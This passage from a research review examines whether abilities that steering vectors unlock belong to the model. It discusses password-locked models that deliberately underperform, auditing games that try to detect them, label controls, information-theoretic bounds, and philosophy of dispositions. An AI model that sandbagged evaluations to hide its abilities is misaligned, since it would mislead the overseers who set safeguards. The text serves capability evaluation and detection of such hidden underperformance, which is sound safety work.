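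Tests on other datasets confirm that much of Qwen2.5-3B's gain from Pan and colleagues' neuron multipliers was specific to MMLU-Pro, the benchmark used to train the multipliers. The model's score changed by less than half a point on four other benchmarks and fell by 2.3 points on GSM8K. It rose by 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but that is only 9 of its 198 questions.

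A gain that fails to transfer may still reflect a real ability. Oak, one of Taylor and colleagues' models, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and training it on a solution to a different kind of task left its hacking score unchanged. Another model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one science solution raised its hacking score by 17 points. An evaluator who relied on transfer would have detected Cedar's underperformance but not Oak's.

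### Models that lack the ability and models that hide nothing

The evaluator can also run the whole procedure, with the same number of labels and the same search, on a model known to lack the ability. If that model's score also rises, the original model's gain may have come from the procedure rather than from an ability it already had.

It is hard to be sure that a model lacks an ability, which is the problem that led the evaluator to try steering. The evaluator could use a much smaller model or, better, one trained without the relevant material. They could also test an invented subject, such as the rules of a made-up game, that can't have appeared in any model's training data. If the score doesn't rise in a weak model, that is only moderately reassuring, because a stronger model might learn more from the same examples.

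A model that has the ability and isn't hiding it is also a useful comparison. Taylor and colleagues had one team train five models, two of them with password locks that lowered their scores on some tests. A second team tried to identify those two using transcripts, prompts and detectors that read the models' activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly.

The second team then fine-tuned the models on single correct solutions written by a stronger model. This fully restored the performance of both underperforming models. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks during the game, so that result came afterward.

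Scores also rose in models that weren't hiding any abilities. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the team continued to suspect it wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team knew was harmless, gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. It gained the same amount when the team trained it on a programming solution instead. A programming solution is very unlikely to have taught the model to solve these problems, so the model probably already had the ability and the ordinary test had missed it.

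A rise in score can therefore be genuine elicitation without being evidence that the model underperformed deliberately. The harmless models give a rough idea of how large a gain must be before it looks suspicious. Part of a small gain may also be luck, because the team trained for many rounds and kept the one that scored best on the test.

Large gains can also be misleading. Training raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by 13. Unlocking Oak therefore doesn't explain the other 22 or so points. Either ordinary testing had understated what Oak could do even when unlocked, or it learned something from the demonstration.

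Using the fine-tuning results, the team classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend using this kind of training to remove underperformance rather than to detect it. They caution that ten models (including those from a practice game) and one team are too few to estimate error rates. Steering vectors trained on correct answers could raise the scores of harmless models in the same way as fine-tuning.

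### Scrambled labels

The evaluator can also shuffle the correct answers among the training questions and rebuild the vector. Each answer letter then appears as often as before, but the answers no longer fit the questions. A single shuffle could give a misleading result by chance, so the evaluator should repeat this perhaps 20 times. With worked solutions, the evaluator can attach each solution to the wrong problem, which keeps the style and the step-by-step format.

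If the gain remains after shuffling, it came from something the shuffled examples still contain, such as the answer format, the letter frequencies or an encouragement to answer at all. If the gain disappears, the correct answers mattered, but they may have taught the model the subject or only shown it which of its existing abilities to use.

This control is especially important for locked models that score below chance. A vector that merely makes such a model choose letters at random will raise its score on a four-choice test from, say, 5% to about 25%, so only the gain above 25% needs another explanation.

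### How much the labels could teach

Forty labels for four-choice questions, the number Tan and colleagues used for most of their Activation Flow results, carry at most

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

A vector of 3,584 sixteen-bit numbers can store 57,344 bits, more than 280 times the 200 bits needed for the answer key to a 100-item test. The vector's small size compared with a LoRA adapter therefore doesn't guarantee that it contains no answers.

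The number of labels limits how much information they can add to the steering vector. Once the evaluator has fixed the model, the questions and the procedure, the vector depends only on the labels. With four options per question, there are 4⁴⁰, or 2⁸⁰, ways to label 40 questions. The procedure can therefore produce at most 2⁸⁰ different vectors, so a vector can carry at most 80 bits from the labels, however many numbers it contains. Choosing the best of 50 settings by test score can add as much as 5.6 bits about the test answers.

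These 80 bits are also about the training questions. Learning which of four metals melts first doesn't help a model identify which of four drugs is toxic. The labels can help on new questions only by pointing to a rule that also applies to them, such as "choose the longest option" or "give the answer you believe is correct".

Selecting a rule that a model can already follow can take very little information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that one label can eliminate many possible rules. Suppose a model could follow any of 1,024 rules, and each four-choice label is consistent with a quarter of those that remain. Five labels, or 10 bits, then leave only one rule, since 4⁵ = 1,024. If the remaining rule is "answer correctly", the labels have elicited an ability the model already had without teaching it any of the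 subject.

But a small number of bits doesn't always mean elicitation. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first can make their first three moves in 9 × 7 × 5 = 315 ways. Specifying a three-move win therefore takes about 8 bits, which is enough to win every game against an opponent that never varies its play.

The form of the examples also matters, because a single worked solution can contain more information than 40 labels. If the solution has 500 tokens and each carries one bit that the model could not have predicted, it contains 500 bits.

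### Measuring what the model absorbs

The limit of 80 bits is what labels could convey, and a model may absorb much less. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much useful information it does absorb, called excess description length. The model predicts each label before training on it, and the cost of a label in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. A label to which the model gave a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits. The measure is

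EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − nL

where pᵢ₋₁ is the probability from the model after training on the first i − 1 labels, n is the number of labels, and L is the average cost of a label on held-out questions after training has finished. The sum is the cost of the labels as the model first met them. Subtracting nL removes the part that would remain unpredictable even after training.

The table applies the formula to 40 four-choice labels in three invented cases.

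| Case (invented numbers) | Cost of each label before training on it | Sum | 40 × final cost | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model already has the ability | 2 bits for the first, 0.3 for the rest | 13.7 | 12 | 1.7 bits |
| The model learns gradually | Falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.3 | 46 | 12 | 34 bits |
| The labels are scrambled | 2 bits throughout | 80 | 80 | 0 bits |

The first two models end with the same test performance, but the second had to absorb 20 times as much information. Scrambled labels give zero because they contain nothing that helps on new questions. Donoway and colleagues prove that the result is zero on average even if the model memorises the labels.

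The result depends on the training method, so evaluators should compare only figures obtained with the same method. A model absorbs a burst of information early in training as it learns the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. A lock can also raise the total even though the model has learned nothing about the subject. If the lock has lowered the probability of the right answer to 1%, encoding the first label takes 6.6 bits instead of 2.

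*Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In controlled experiments that varied whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand, bringing out an existing ability required orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. The measure is therefore a promising clue to whether the model already had an ability, although the tic-tac-toe example shows that a simple enough ability can also be taught with little information.

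In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and others trained only a limited number of randomly chosen weights and measured how much this closed the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights increased. This pattern held across subjects, task formats, model sizes and families, including reasoning models.

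A hundred randomly chosen weights seem unlikely to hold a subject's worth of knowledge, so this is good evidence that the model was already capable of much of what fine-tuning adds. But the gap may reflect format as well as ability, as it did in Sinii and colleagues' experiments. And 100 sixteen-bit weights can store 1,600 bits, enough for the answers to 800 four-choice questions. The paper describes its results only as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching.

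### Pathways the model does not normally use

An edit can produce the right behaviour through a part of the network that the model does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this for patching, which works like grafting but takes the new coordinate from a single run on another input.

Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). It then outputs

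0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

which equals x. The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output, but it is always zero.

Running the network on the input 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1). We then patch in the coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on the input 5. The coordinate rises by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5, even though the third value, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The patch picked up the difference between the inputs from the first value, which the network ignores, and changed the output through the second, which is normally 0.

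Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a language model completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. A direction that seemed to carry the order of the names turned up in a layer that, according to earlier research, contributes almost nothing to the task. They also showed that small changes to a model's weights can alter a fact through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store it. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

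Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions and regard them as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across many values. They also dispute the evidence from the language model. In the layers in question, patching produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model itself solved 91.6% of the problems. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

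Their main argument is that the test for an illusion can flag a sound direction. The test removes the part of a direction that later calculations ignore, patches along what remains, and flags the direction if the effect shrinks. In the toy network, the obviously sound direction is (0, 0, 1), which picks out the value that carries the signal. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test flags the direction.

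That calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and they expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy. In this example, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because patching along the rescaled direction gives exactly 5. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the direction that works through the dormant value. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable here.

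The dispute doesn't change the finding that a successful edit may not work the way the model normally does. Makelov and colleagues think patches to the residual stream, where most steering is done, are less prone to this problem. An evaluator can check for it by finding cases where the model succeeds without steering and seeing whether its activations shift along the steering vector. If they don't, the vector probably works by a different mechanism. The knowledge behind the answers may still be the model's, but the steered score is then a poorer guide to how the model would perform on its own.

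### Many vectors with the same effect

It is tempting to think that a vector which unlocks chemistry must show where the model keeps its chemistry. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one vector in this way. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activation. If another vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then

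J(v + u) = Jv

so adding u makes no difference to the output. When such a u exists, so do infinitely many, since any multiple of it works as well.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and a single output responds to them with J = (2, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (2, −2) point in different directions, but both raise the output by 2. On another prompt, J might be (2, 2), and then the first vector still raises the output by 2 while the second leaves it unchanged. Their effects can also differ under stronger steering, because J does not capture the curvature of the later layers. Two vectors are interchangeable in practice only if their effects match across many prompts and strengths.

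Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait, they built a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs and added a random vector at right angles to it. A classifier then scored the models' answers to 100 prompts with and without the random vector. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 they treat as negligible and about what chance variation would produce with 100 prompts.

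This evidence is weaker than it looks because the added vectors had length 1. If the steering vectors were much longer, the additions would barely change them, and so would have made no difference even if only one direction worked.

They also compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the scores they produced differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in partly opposite directions and still gave similar scores. They take this as strong support for their view, but the scores could also be similar because neither vector changed the sentiment much. A comparison with the unsteered model would show whether this was the case.

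Other results make the conclusion credible despite these weaknesses. More than 800 orthogonal vectors made one model write code, and Activation Flow unlocked models along directions nearly orthogonal to those from honest runs. So an evaluator shouldn't read much into a vector's direction, and two teams that find different vectors haven't contradicted each other. The existence of many working vectors doesn't count against the ability itself. If several unrelated vectors, each built from a few labels, all raise the score on new questions, an accident in one of them is less likely to explain the gain.

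### A worked verdict

Suppose an evaluator tests a model, M, on 200 held-out four-choice chemistry questions whose correct answers are split evenly among the four letters. The evaluator builds a steering vector from 40 other labelled questions and runs the checks.

| Condition (invented numbers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| M without steering | 30% |
| M with the best of 50 prompts | 34% |
| M with the vector | 58% |
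| M with the best of 99 random vectors | 33% |
| M with vectors from shuffled labels, 20 repeats | 31% on average, 35% at most |
| M on 200 questions by other writers | 29% without the vector, 49% with it |
| A small model with no knowledge of chemistry, same procedure | 25% before, 28% after |
| A model similar to M that hides nothing, same procedure | 36% before, 46% after |

The vector beats the best prompt by 24 points, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The random vectors show that disturbing M isn't enough to produce this gain. The vectors made from shuffled labels produced almost no gain, even though those labels had the same format and letter frequencies, so the correct answers mattered.

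They could hardly have taught M the chemistry. They carry at most 80 bits, all about other questions, and the same procedure raised the small model's score by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. M gained 28 points on the first dataset and 20 on the questions by other writers, so a shortcut in the first dataset might explain part of the gain. M therefore very probably already had most of the knowledge behind its steered score, and 49% is the more cautious estimate of its accuracy on questions of this kind.

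It is less clear whether M was hiding that knowledge. The similar model, which hides nothing, gained 10 points on the same questions, and M gained 18 points more than that, with a standard error of about 7. The difference is suspicious, but it rests on a single comparison model, and harmless models differ in how much they gain. The evaluator should choose safeguards on the assumption that M has the knowledge, and test more comparison models before concluding that it underperformed on purpose. If the small model had risen to 45%, the evaluator could not have concluded from M's gain that it had the knowledge, because the procedure would have produced a similar gain in a model with no chemistry knowledge to elicit.

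## Whether an ability unlocked by steering is the model's own

Even an evaluator who knows exactly what a steering vector contains may not know whether to call the ability it unlocked the model's own. The answer depends partly on what it means to have an ability, a question philosophers debated long before language models existed. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with stimulating a muscle. The other accounts below were developed for other questions, so applying them to steering goes beyond the original work.

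### Four test cases

The same four cases can test each account.

- The password lock: a graft restores the stronger answers of a model locked to imitate a weaker one.
- The reasoning vector: the vector from Mack and Turner's arithmetic experiment makes a model write out its working.
- The trained edit: researchers train a LoReFT edit on thousands of complete solutions, and the model's score on new problems rises from 20% to 60% (invented numbers).
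- The untrained network: the weights are still the random numbers from before training. Researchers optimise a vector until the network's most probable continuation of "The capital of France is" is "Paris".

The last case is hypothetical but easy to construct. A transformer gives each token j the score ⟨uⱼ,h⟩, where h is the final activation and uⱼ is a fixed vector for that token. Suppose the token vectors have length 1 and random directions. Adding α times the vector for "Paris" to h then raises the score of "Paris" by α. In 3,584 dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so each of the other 150,000 or so scores almost certainly rises by less than 0.1α. A large enough α therefore gives "Paris" the highest score, even when the question is about Spain, so an account that credits this network with the ability to name the capital of France is wrong.

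### Whether the model would succeed if it tried

The definition of capability as reliable success if the system "tried" comes from Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from a simpler definition that they think most researchers use, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling rule. This is too generous, because a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly without doing any addition.

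They therefore require that, under some set of conditions, the following holds reliably across questions:

if aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, the model succeeds

Harding and Sharadin call meeting the first half "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. To test for it, an evaluator changes the question. If the question asks for 23 plus 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model that always outputs 57 fails because its answer stays the same when the number changes. The evaluator discards answers that fail and measures success on the rest. If a model tries on 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of those right, its success rate when trying is 90%, although its ordinary score is 36%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

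A steering vector can make a model try, but we can tell whether it tried only from its steered answers. The unlocked model passes this test because its answers depend on the questions, while the untrained network fails because it gives the same answer for France and Spain. The reasoning vector has a different role. Harding and Sharadin argue that asking a model to work step by step doesn't change whether it tries, but makes it more likely to succeed when it does, and a vector with the same effect would do likewise.

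This test fails on some real locks. Tan and colleagues trained models to choose the letter after the correct one. Such a model's answers change when the substance of the question changes but not when only the wording does, so the test would classify it as trying hard and always failing. The definition itself works better here, because "choose the letter after the right one" explains the answers better than "answer correctly" does, but the evaluator has to think of that explanation first.

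The trained edit also passes the test, and whether the ability is the model's own then depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, or equivalently with the function it computes. Steering changes the function but not the weights, so the two definitions no longer agree. If an edit counts as a condition, like a prompt, then any edit that works shows that the original model has the capability, even an edit trained on thousands of solutions. If it creates a new model, as they say fine-tuning does, its success shows only what the new model can do.

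They do accept that fine-tuning with very little compute can provide indirect evidence about the original model. The same reasoning would favour vectors that take little compute to produce over heavily trained edits. But low compute isn't enough by itself, since the "Paris" vector takes almost none.

A model that never tries to do something is harder to classify. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could make a model write hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that training removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin discuss requiring that some action be practically available to the model, meaning the model has a reasonable probability of taking it. Under this requirement, an unsteered model would lack an ability that only steering can reveal.

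A defender of the original definition can reply that having a general ability is different from being able to use it in a particular deployment. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write harmful text but can't exercise it in that deployment. Similarly, a model might have a general ability that nobody can elicit through a chat window.

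### Whether steering removes an obstacle

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 work. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses it to ask when a machine's strange failures reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial.

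In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without assuming that models have human-like knowledge. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail.

A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it because the test makes an irrelevant demand. For example, a model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example about understanding false beliefs. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format, while the probabilities it gives to different endings of a story reveal the skill.

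Another is a limit on computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state several times before it answers. It had to fill in a blank in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the glow sticks were too big. With the same weights and the same question, it preferred "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks" after more rounds.

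The third is interference between mechanisms. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The networks learned a general method, but answers they had memorised kept lowering their test scores until further training removed the memorised answers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that if competing circuits sometimes interfere like this, it may be reasonable to discount some of a model's errors.

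On this account, a password lock counts as interference, and a demand for an immediate answer counts as a limit on computation. The graft and the reasoning vector remove these obstacles, so both abilities belong to the model. Millière and Rathkopf also suggest that a failure is due to an obstacle when its cause lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to the system's successes. If Tan and colleagues are right that early layers write a signal to underperform, that signal meets this criterion, because it plays no part in finding the right answer.

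The ability unlocked by the trained edit may or may not be the model's own. If the edit stops the model from answering too early, it removes an obstacle. If it calculates part of the solution, some of the competence lies in the edit. The untrained network is the clearest case of an ability that isn't the model's own. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition because it couldn't handle new ones. The "Paris" vector stores only one answer, so by the same reasoning it doesn't make the network competent.

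The weak point is the phrase "ideal conditions", because if these could include any edit, a model would be competent at everything an edit could make it do. A defender can answer that an obstacle must be something a researcher can identify, and Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking for it inside the model. That makes the claim testable but sets a high standard, which most steering experiments don't meet because they show that a score rose without showing what obstacle the vector removed.

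*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that a model's probabilities represent its competence, while its responses to prompts represent its performance. Reading competence from probabilities works for the grammar example but not for a password lock, because training the lock also lowers the probability of the right answers. An evaluator would find the ability in the probabilities only by including the password in the text.

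### Masks, finks and missing parts

Fragility is what philosophers call a disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object does not seem to need to do anything to have a disposition, so a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On the obvious analysis, a fragile thing would break if someone struck it.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) explains why this fails. In his example, a sorcerer guards a fragile glass and will make it tough the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile, since it is exactly like others from the same production line, but it wouldn't break if struck. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it disappears when someone tests it. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as an antidote stops a poison from killing. *Teleological Dispositions* credits the term "mask" to Johnston and the antidote example to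 Bird.

A password lock resembles what philosophers call a mask, which stops an ability from showing but leaves it intact, because the weights that can produce the right answer stay the same before, during and after the test. A service that switched to a weaker model whenever it detected a test would be a fink, which removes the ability when it is tested. Steering can overcome a mask, but it can't undo the switch, since the evaluator would be adding the vector to the weaker model.

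Lewis repairs the analysis by requiring a causal basis. An object has a disposition if it has some internal property B such that, if the stimulus occurred and the object kept B for long enough, the two would together cause the response. B must also include every internal property needed to cause the response. Suppose breaking requires two internal properties, and a glass has one but would gain the other only when struck. The glass would break if struck, but Lewis denies that it is fragile beforehand, because it lacks part of the basis.

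A trained edit supplies part of an ability when it contains steps that the model could not produce. The edited model succeeds, but the original had only part of what success requires. An untrained network has none of it, even if a particular vector makes it output "Paris". Its disposition to output "Paris" when it receives that vector is different from a disposition to name a country's capital when asked.

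Some philosophers would deny that a lock is a mask. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that an agent's own contrary dispositions can't mask its disposition to follow a rule if they are internal and relatively permanent. A lock trained into the weights is both, so by this reasoning the model lacks the ability to answer without the password. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* reports that Choi rejects built-in finks because he sees no clear difference between the plausible examples and the absurd ones. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues instead that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept built-in ones.

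The best argument for the mask description is that researchers can often separate the lock from the model. Tan and colleagues trained some of their locks as LoRA adapters, and removing an adapter restores the original model, much like unwrapping a glass. Researchers can't remove a lock as cleanly when it is spread through all the weights, so the objection is stronger in that case.

The dispute may also matter less than it seems. Lewis suggests that it may be only a matter of book-keeping whether we say that an antidote masks a poison's power to kill, or that a poison is something that kills when taken without its antidote. Similarly, "a masked ability to answer" and "an ability to answer with the password" could describe the same model. Lewis's own analysis of dispositions does not settle the matter. *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) argues that the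 analysis handles finks but not masks. *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* (Gundersen, 2017) examines the same problem and a related one about mimics, things that behave as if they had a disposition they lack.

A steered model might only mimic an ability if it reaches right answers by an abnormal route. Lewis discusses a similar case. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. Lewis can't decide whether calling the dish fragile would be false or only misleading. HIV also kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections, but people still call it lethal.

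Whether it matters how steering produces an ability depends on the concept being applied. "Understands chemistry" may work like "fragile", which depends on how a result comes about, while "can help someone make a poison" works like "lethal", which depends only on the result. If steering produces correct instructions through a normally inactive pathway, an evaluator may doubt that the model understands the subject but should still count the instructions as a danger.

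### The model and the vector together

The ability might still come from the vector. Lewis describes Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt, but the disposition that protects him belongs to his brother. In the same way, the untrained network outputs "Paris" only because of what the researchers put in the vector.

Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation instead of the body's natural motor control. They argue from this that behaviour produced by steering can't necessarily be reached by prompting. The comparison also suggests a stronger conclusion, which they don't draw. If an electrical pulse bends your finger, the movement isn't your act, so perhaps an ability that appears only under steering belongs to the model and the vector together.

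But the pulse still shows that the muscle works. If you can't bend the finger yourself, the pulse helps a doctor tell whether the fault is in the muscle or in the signals that reach it. Similarly, grafting a locked model shows that the machinery for answering is intact, even if the unsteered model never uses it without the password.

The comparison fits the untrained network best, since the same push always produces the same word. It fits the reasoning vector poorly, because one fixed push leads to a different calculation for each problem. If a pulse made someone pick up a pen and solve whatever problem was on the page, we would learn a lot about that person.

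No language model produces anything without an input, so if every ability that needs a steering vector belongs to the model and the vector together, every ability that needs a prompt seems to belong to the model and the prompt together. A defender of the view that steered abilities belong to the pair can reply that training prepares a model for prompts, whereas steering puts it into states that no prompt reproduces. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the model contributes less to the answer when steered.

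Attributing the ability to the model and the steering vector together is useful because it raises the question of who could combine them. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, and note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it on its own. What a user can do with steering depends on whether they have access to the model's internals.

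### How much the intervention adds

Perhaps ownership is a matter of degree, and the less an intervention adds, the more the ability is the model's own. Some researchers already treat capability itself as a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by the probability that a model solves them into those that are practically impossible for it, those it solves with reliability above a chosen threshold, and an unstable frontier in between.

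On this scale, a vector that raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 70% makes an existing ability more reliable, while one that starts from practically zero seems more likely to have added something. But a good password lock can also push the chance of success close to zero without removing the ability, so the starting probability measures how hidden an ability is, not how much the vector supplied.

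Measuring the intervention's contribution directly is better, for example by counting the bits it could have taken from its training data. Picking "Paris" from 150,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, and the untrained network's vector supplies all of them. The reasoning vector was found without using any answers, so it supplies none of the products.

A single figure can still mislead, because a small intervention can supply the whole of a small ability. It is often more informative to ask which part the intervention supplied. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that handle both images and text. It splits a task into steps, controls the information available to each, and defines

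Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

where X = 1 means that the model succeeds at step X, and A is the state of the earlier results on which X depends. The paper calls success without any help natural capability, and success with correct earlier results intrinsic capability. A third measure gives success with false ones.

Suppose a model must read two numbers from a chart and subtract them. It answers 40% of questions correctly unaided, 90% when the evaluator supplies the correct numbers, and 10% when the evaluator supplies wrong ones. The model subtracts well but reads charts poorly. The 90% is evidence only about its subtraction, because the evaluator read the chart for it.

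An evaluator could divide the credit for a steered success in the same way. If Venhoff and colleagues are right about their vectors, the skills came from the base model and the timing of their use came from the reasoning model. That description is more helpful than crediting the base model with some percentage of the ability.

Decisions often need a yes or no, which treating ownership as a matter of degree does not provide. Developers could set a threshold, as they already do for other scores that vary continuously, but they would need a reason for where to set it, and no one has yet justified a threshold for any measure of ownership.

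### Predictions under stated access

An instrumentalist would ask only what a model will do for someone with a given kind of access, not whether the ability is the model's own. Some researchers define capability in a way that fits this approach. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, and treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) estimates a system's levels of several abilities from its successes and failures, but does not treat statistical factors extracted from test scores as real things inside the system.

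An instrumentalist would give Tan and colleagues' locked models three separate scores: one with the lock on, one with the lock off, and one for someone with access to the model's internals and a few labelled questions. On this view, asking which score reflects the model's true ability would add nothing.

This approach is attractive for safety decisions, which depend on what particular people can do. But evaluators also need to predict the results of methods nobody has tried, and those predictions depend on where the steered ability comes from. If it comes from the model's weights, other methods will probably reach it too, and it should extend to new questions. If it comes from the vector, neither is likely.

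The instrumentalist can accept this and treat "the ability is in the weights" as a summary of such predictions. That is a good reply, but the instrumentalist account then differs little in practice from the competence account, because an evaluator would have to run the same experiments on the model's internals to justify either claim.

### Where the verdicts differ

| View | Password lock | Reasoning vector | Trained edit | Untrained network |
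|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success if the model tried | The model's | The model's | The model's only if the edit counts as a condition | No ability, because the network never tries |
| Competence | The model's, once the interference stops | The model's, once it has room to calculate | Depends on what the edit changed | None, because nothing generalises |
| Dispositions | Masked, or absent if built-in masks are impossible | Present when the model can write out its working | Incomplete if the edit adds missing steps | Absent |
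| Model and vector as a pair | The pair's, with the basis in the model | The pair's, with the basis in the model | The pair's, with the basis probably in both | The pair's, with the basis in the vector |
| Degree | Almost wholly the model's | Almost wholly the model's | Shared | The vector's |
| Predictions only | High scores with the password or the graft | High scores with the vector, and probably with a good prompt | High scores for those who have the edit | One fixed answer, whatever the question |

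The views differ on the trained edit mainly because its description leaves out important facts. Suppose the edit raises the model's score from 20% to 60%, and a vector trained only on right-or-wrong marks raises the same model's score from 20% to 50%. Then about three quarters of the edit's gain probably didn't require the content of the solutions. Under the competence and degree views, most of the gain would be the model's own. More evidence of this kind would not settle whether the edited model is still the same model, which is partly a matter of convention.

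The disagreement about the password lock is different because both sides can accept all the facts, including what the weights contain, what the password does and what happens under a graft, and still disagree about whether to call the ability masked or absent. An evaluator can leave that disagreement unresolved.

The two accounts of ability conflict more seriously when a model's ability is locked without any password, which is closer to the situation of an evaluator whose prompts have all failed. Suppose only a vector brings out a model's knowledge of toxic chemistry, and controls show that the vector didn't supply it. On the competence account, the knowledge is the model's, but if ability requires a practically available action, the unsteered model lacks the ability. Park and colleagues' image generator, which drew women in hats only after an internal edit, may have been such a case.

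For a safety decision, the choice between these answers should depend on what access users will have. A developer that plans to publish the weights should treat the knowledge as the model's, because anyone who downloads them can add a steering vector. If users will have only a chat window, the narrower answer describes what they can do today, but a better prompt could make it false.
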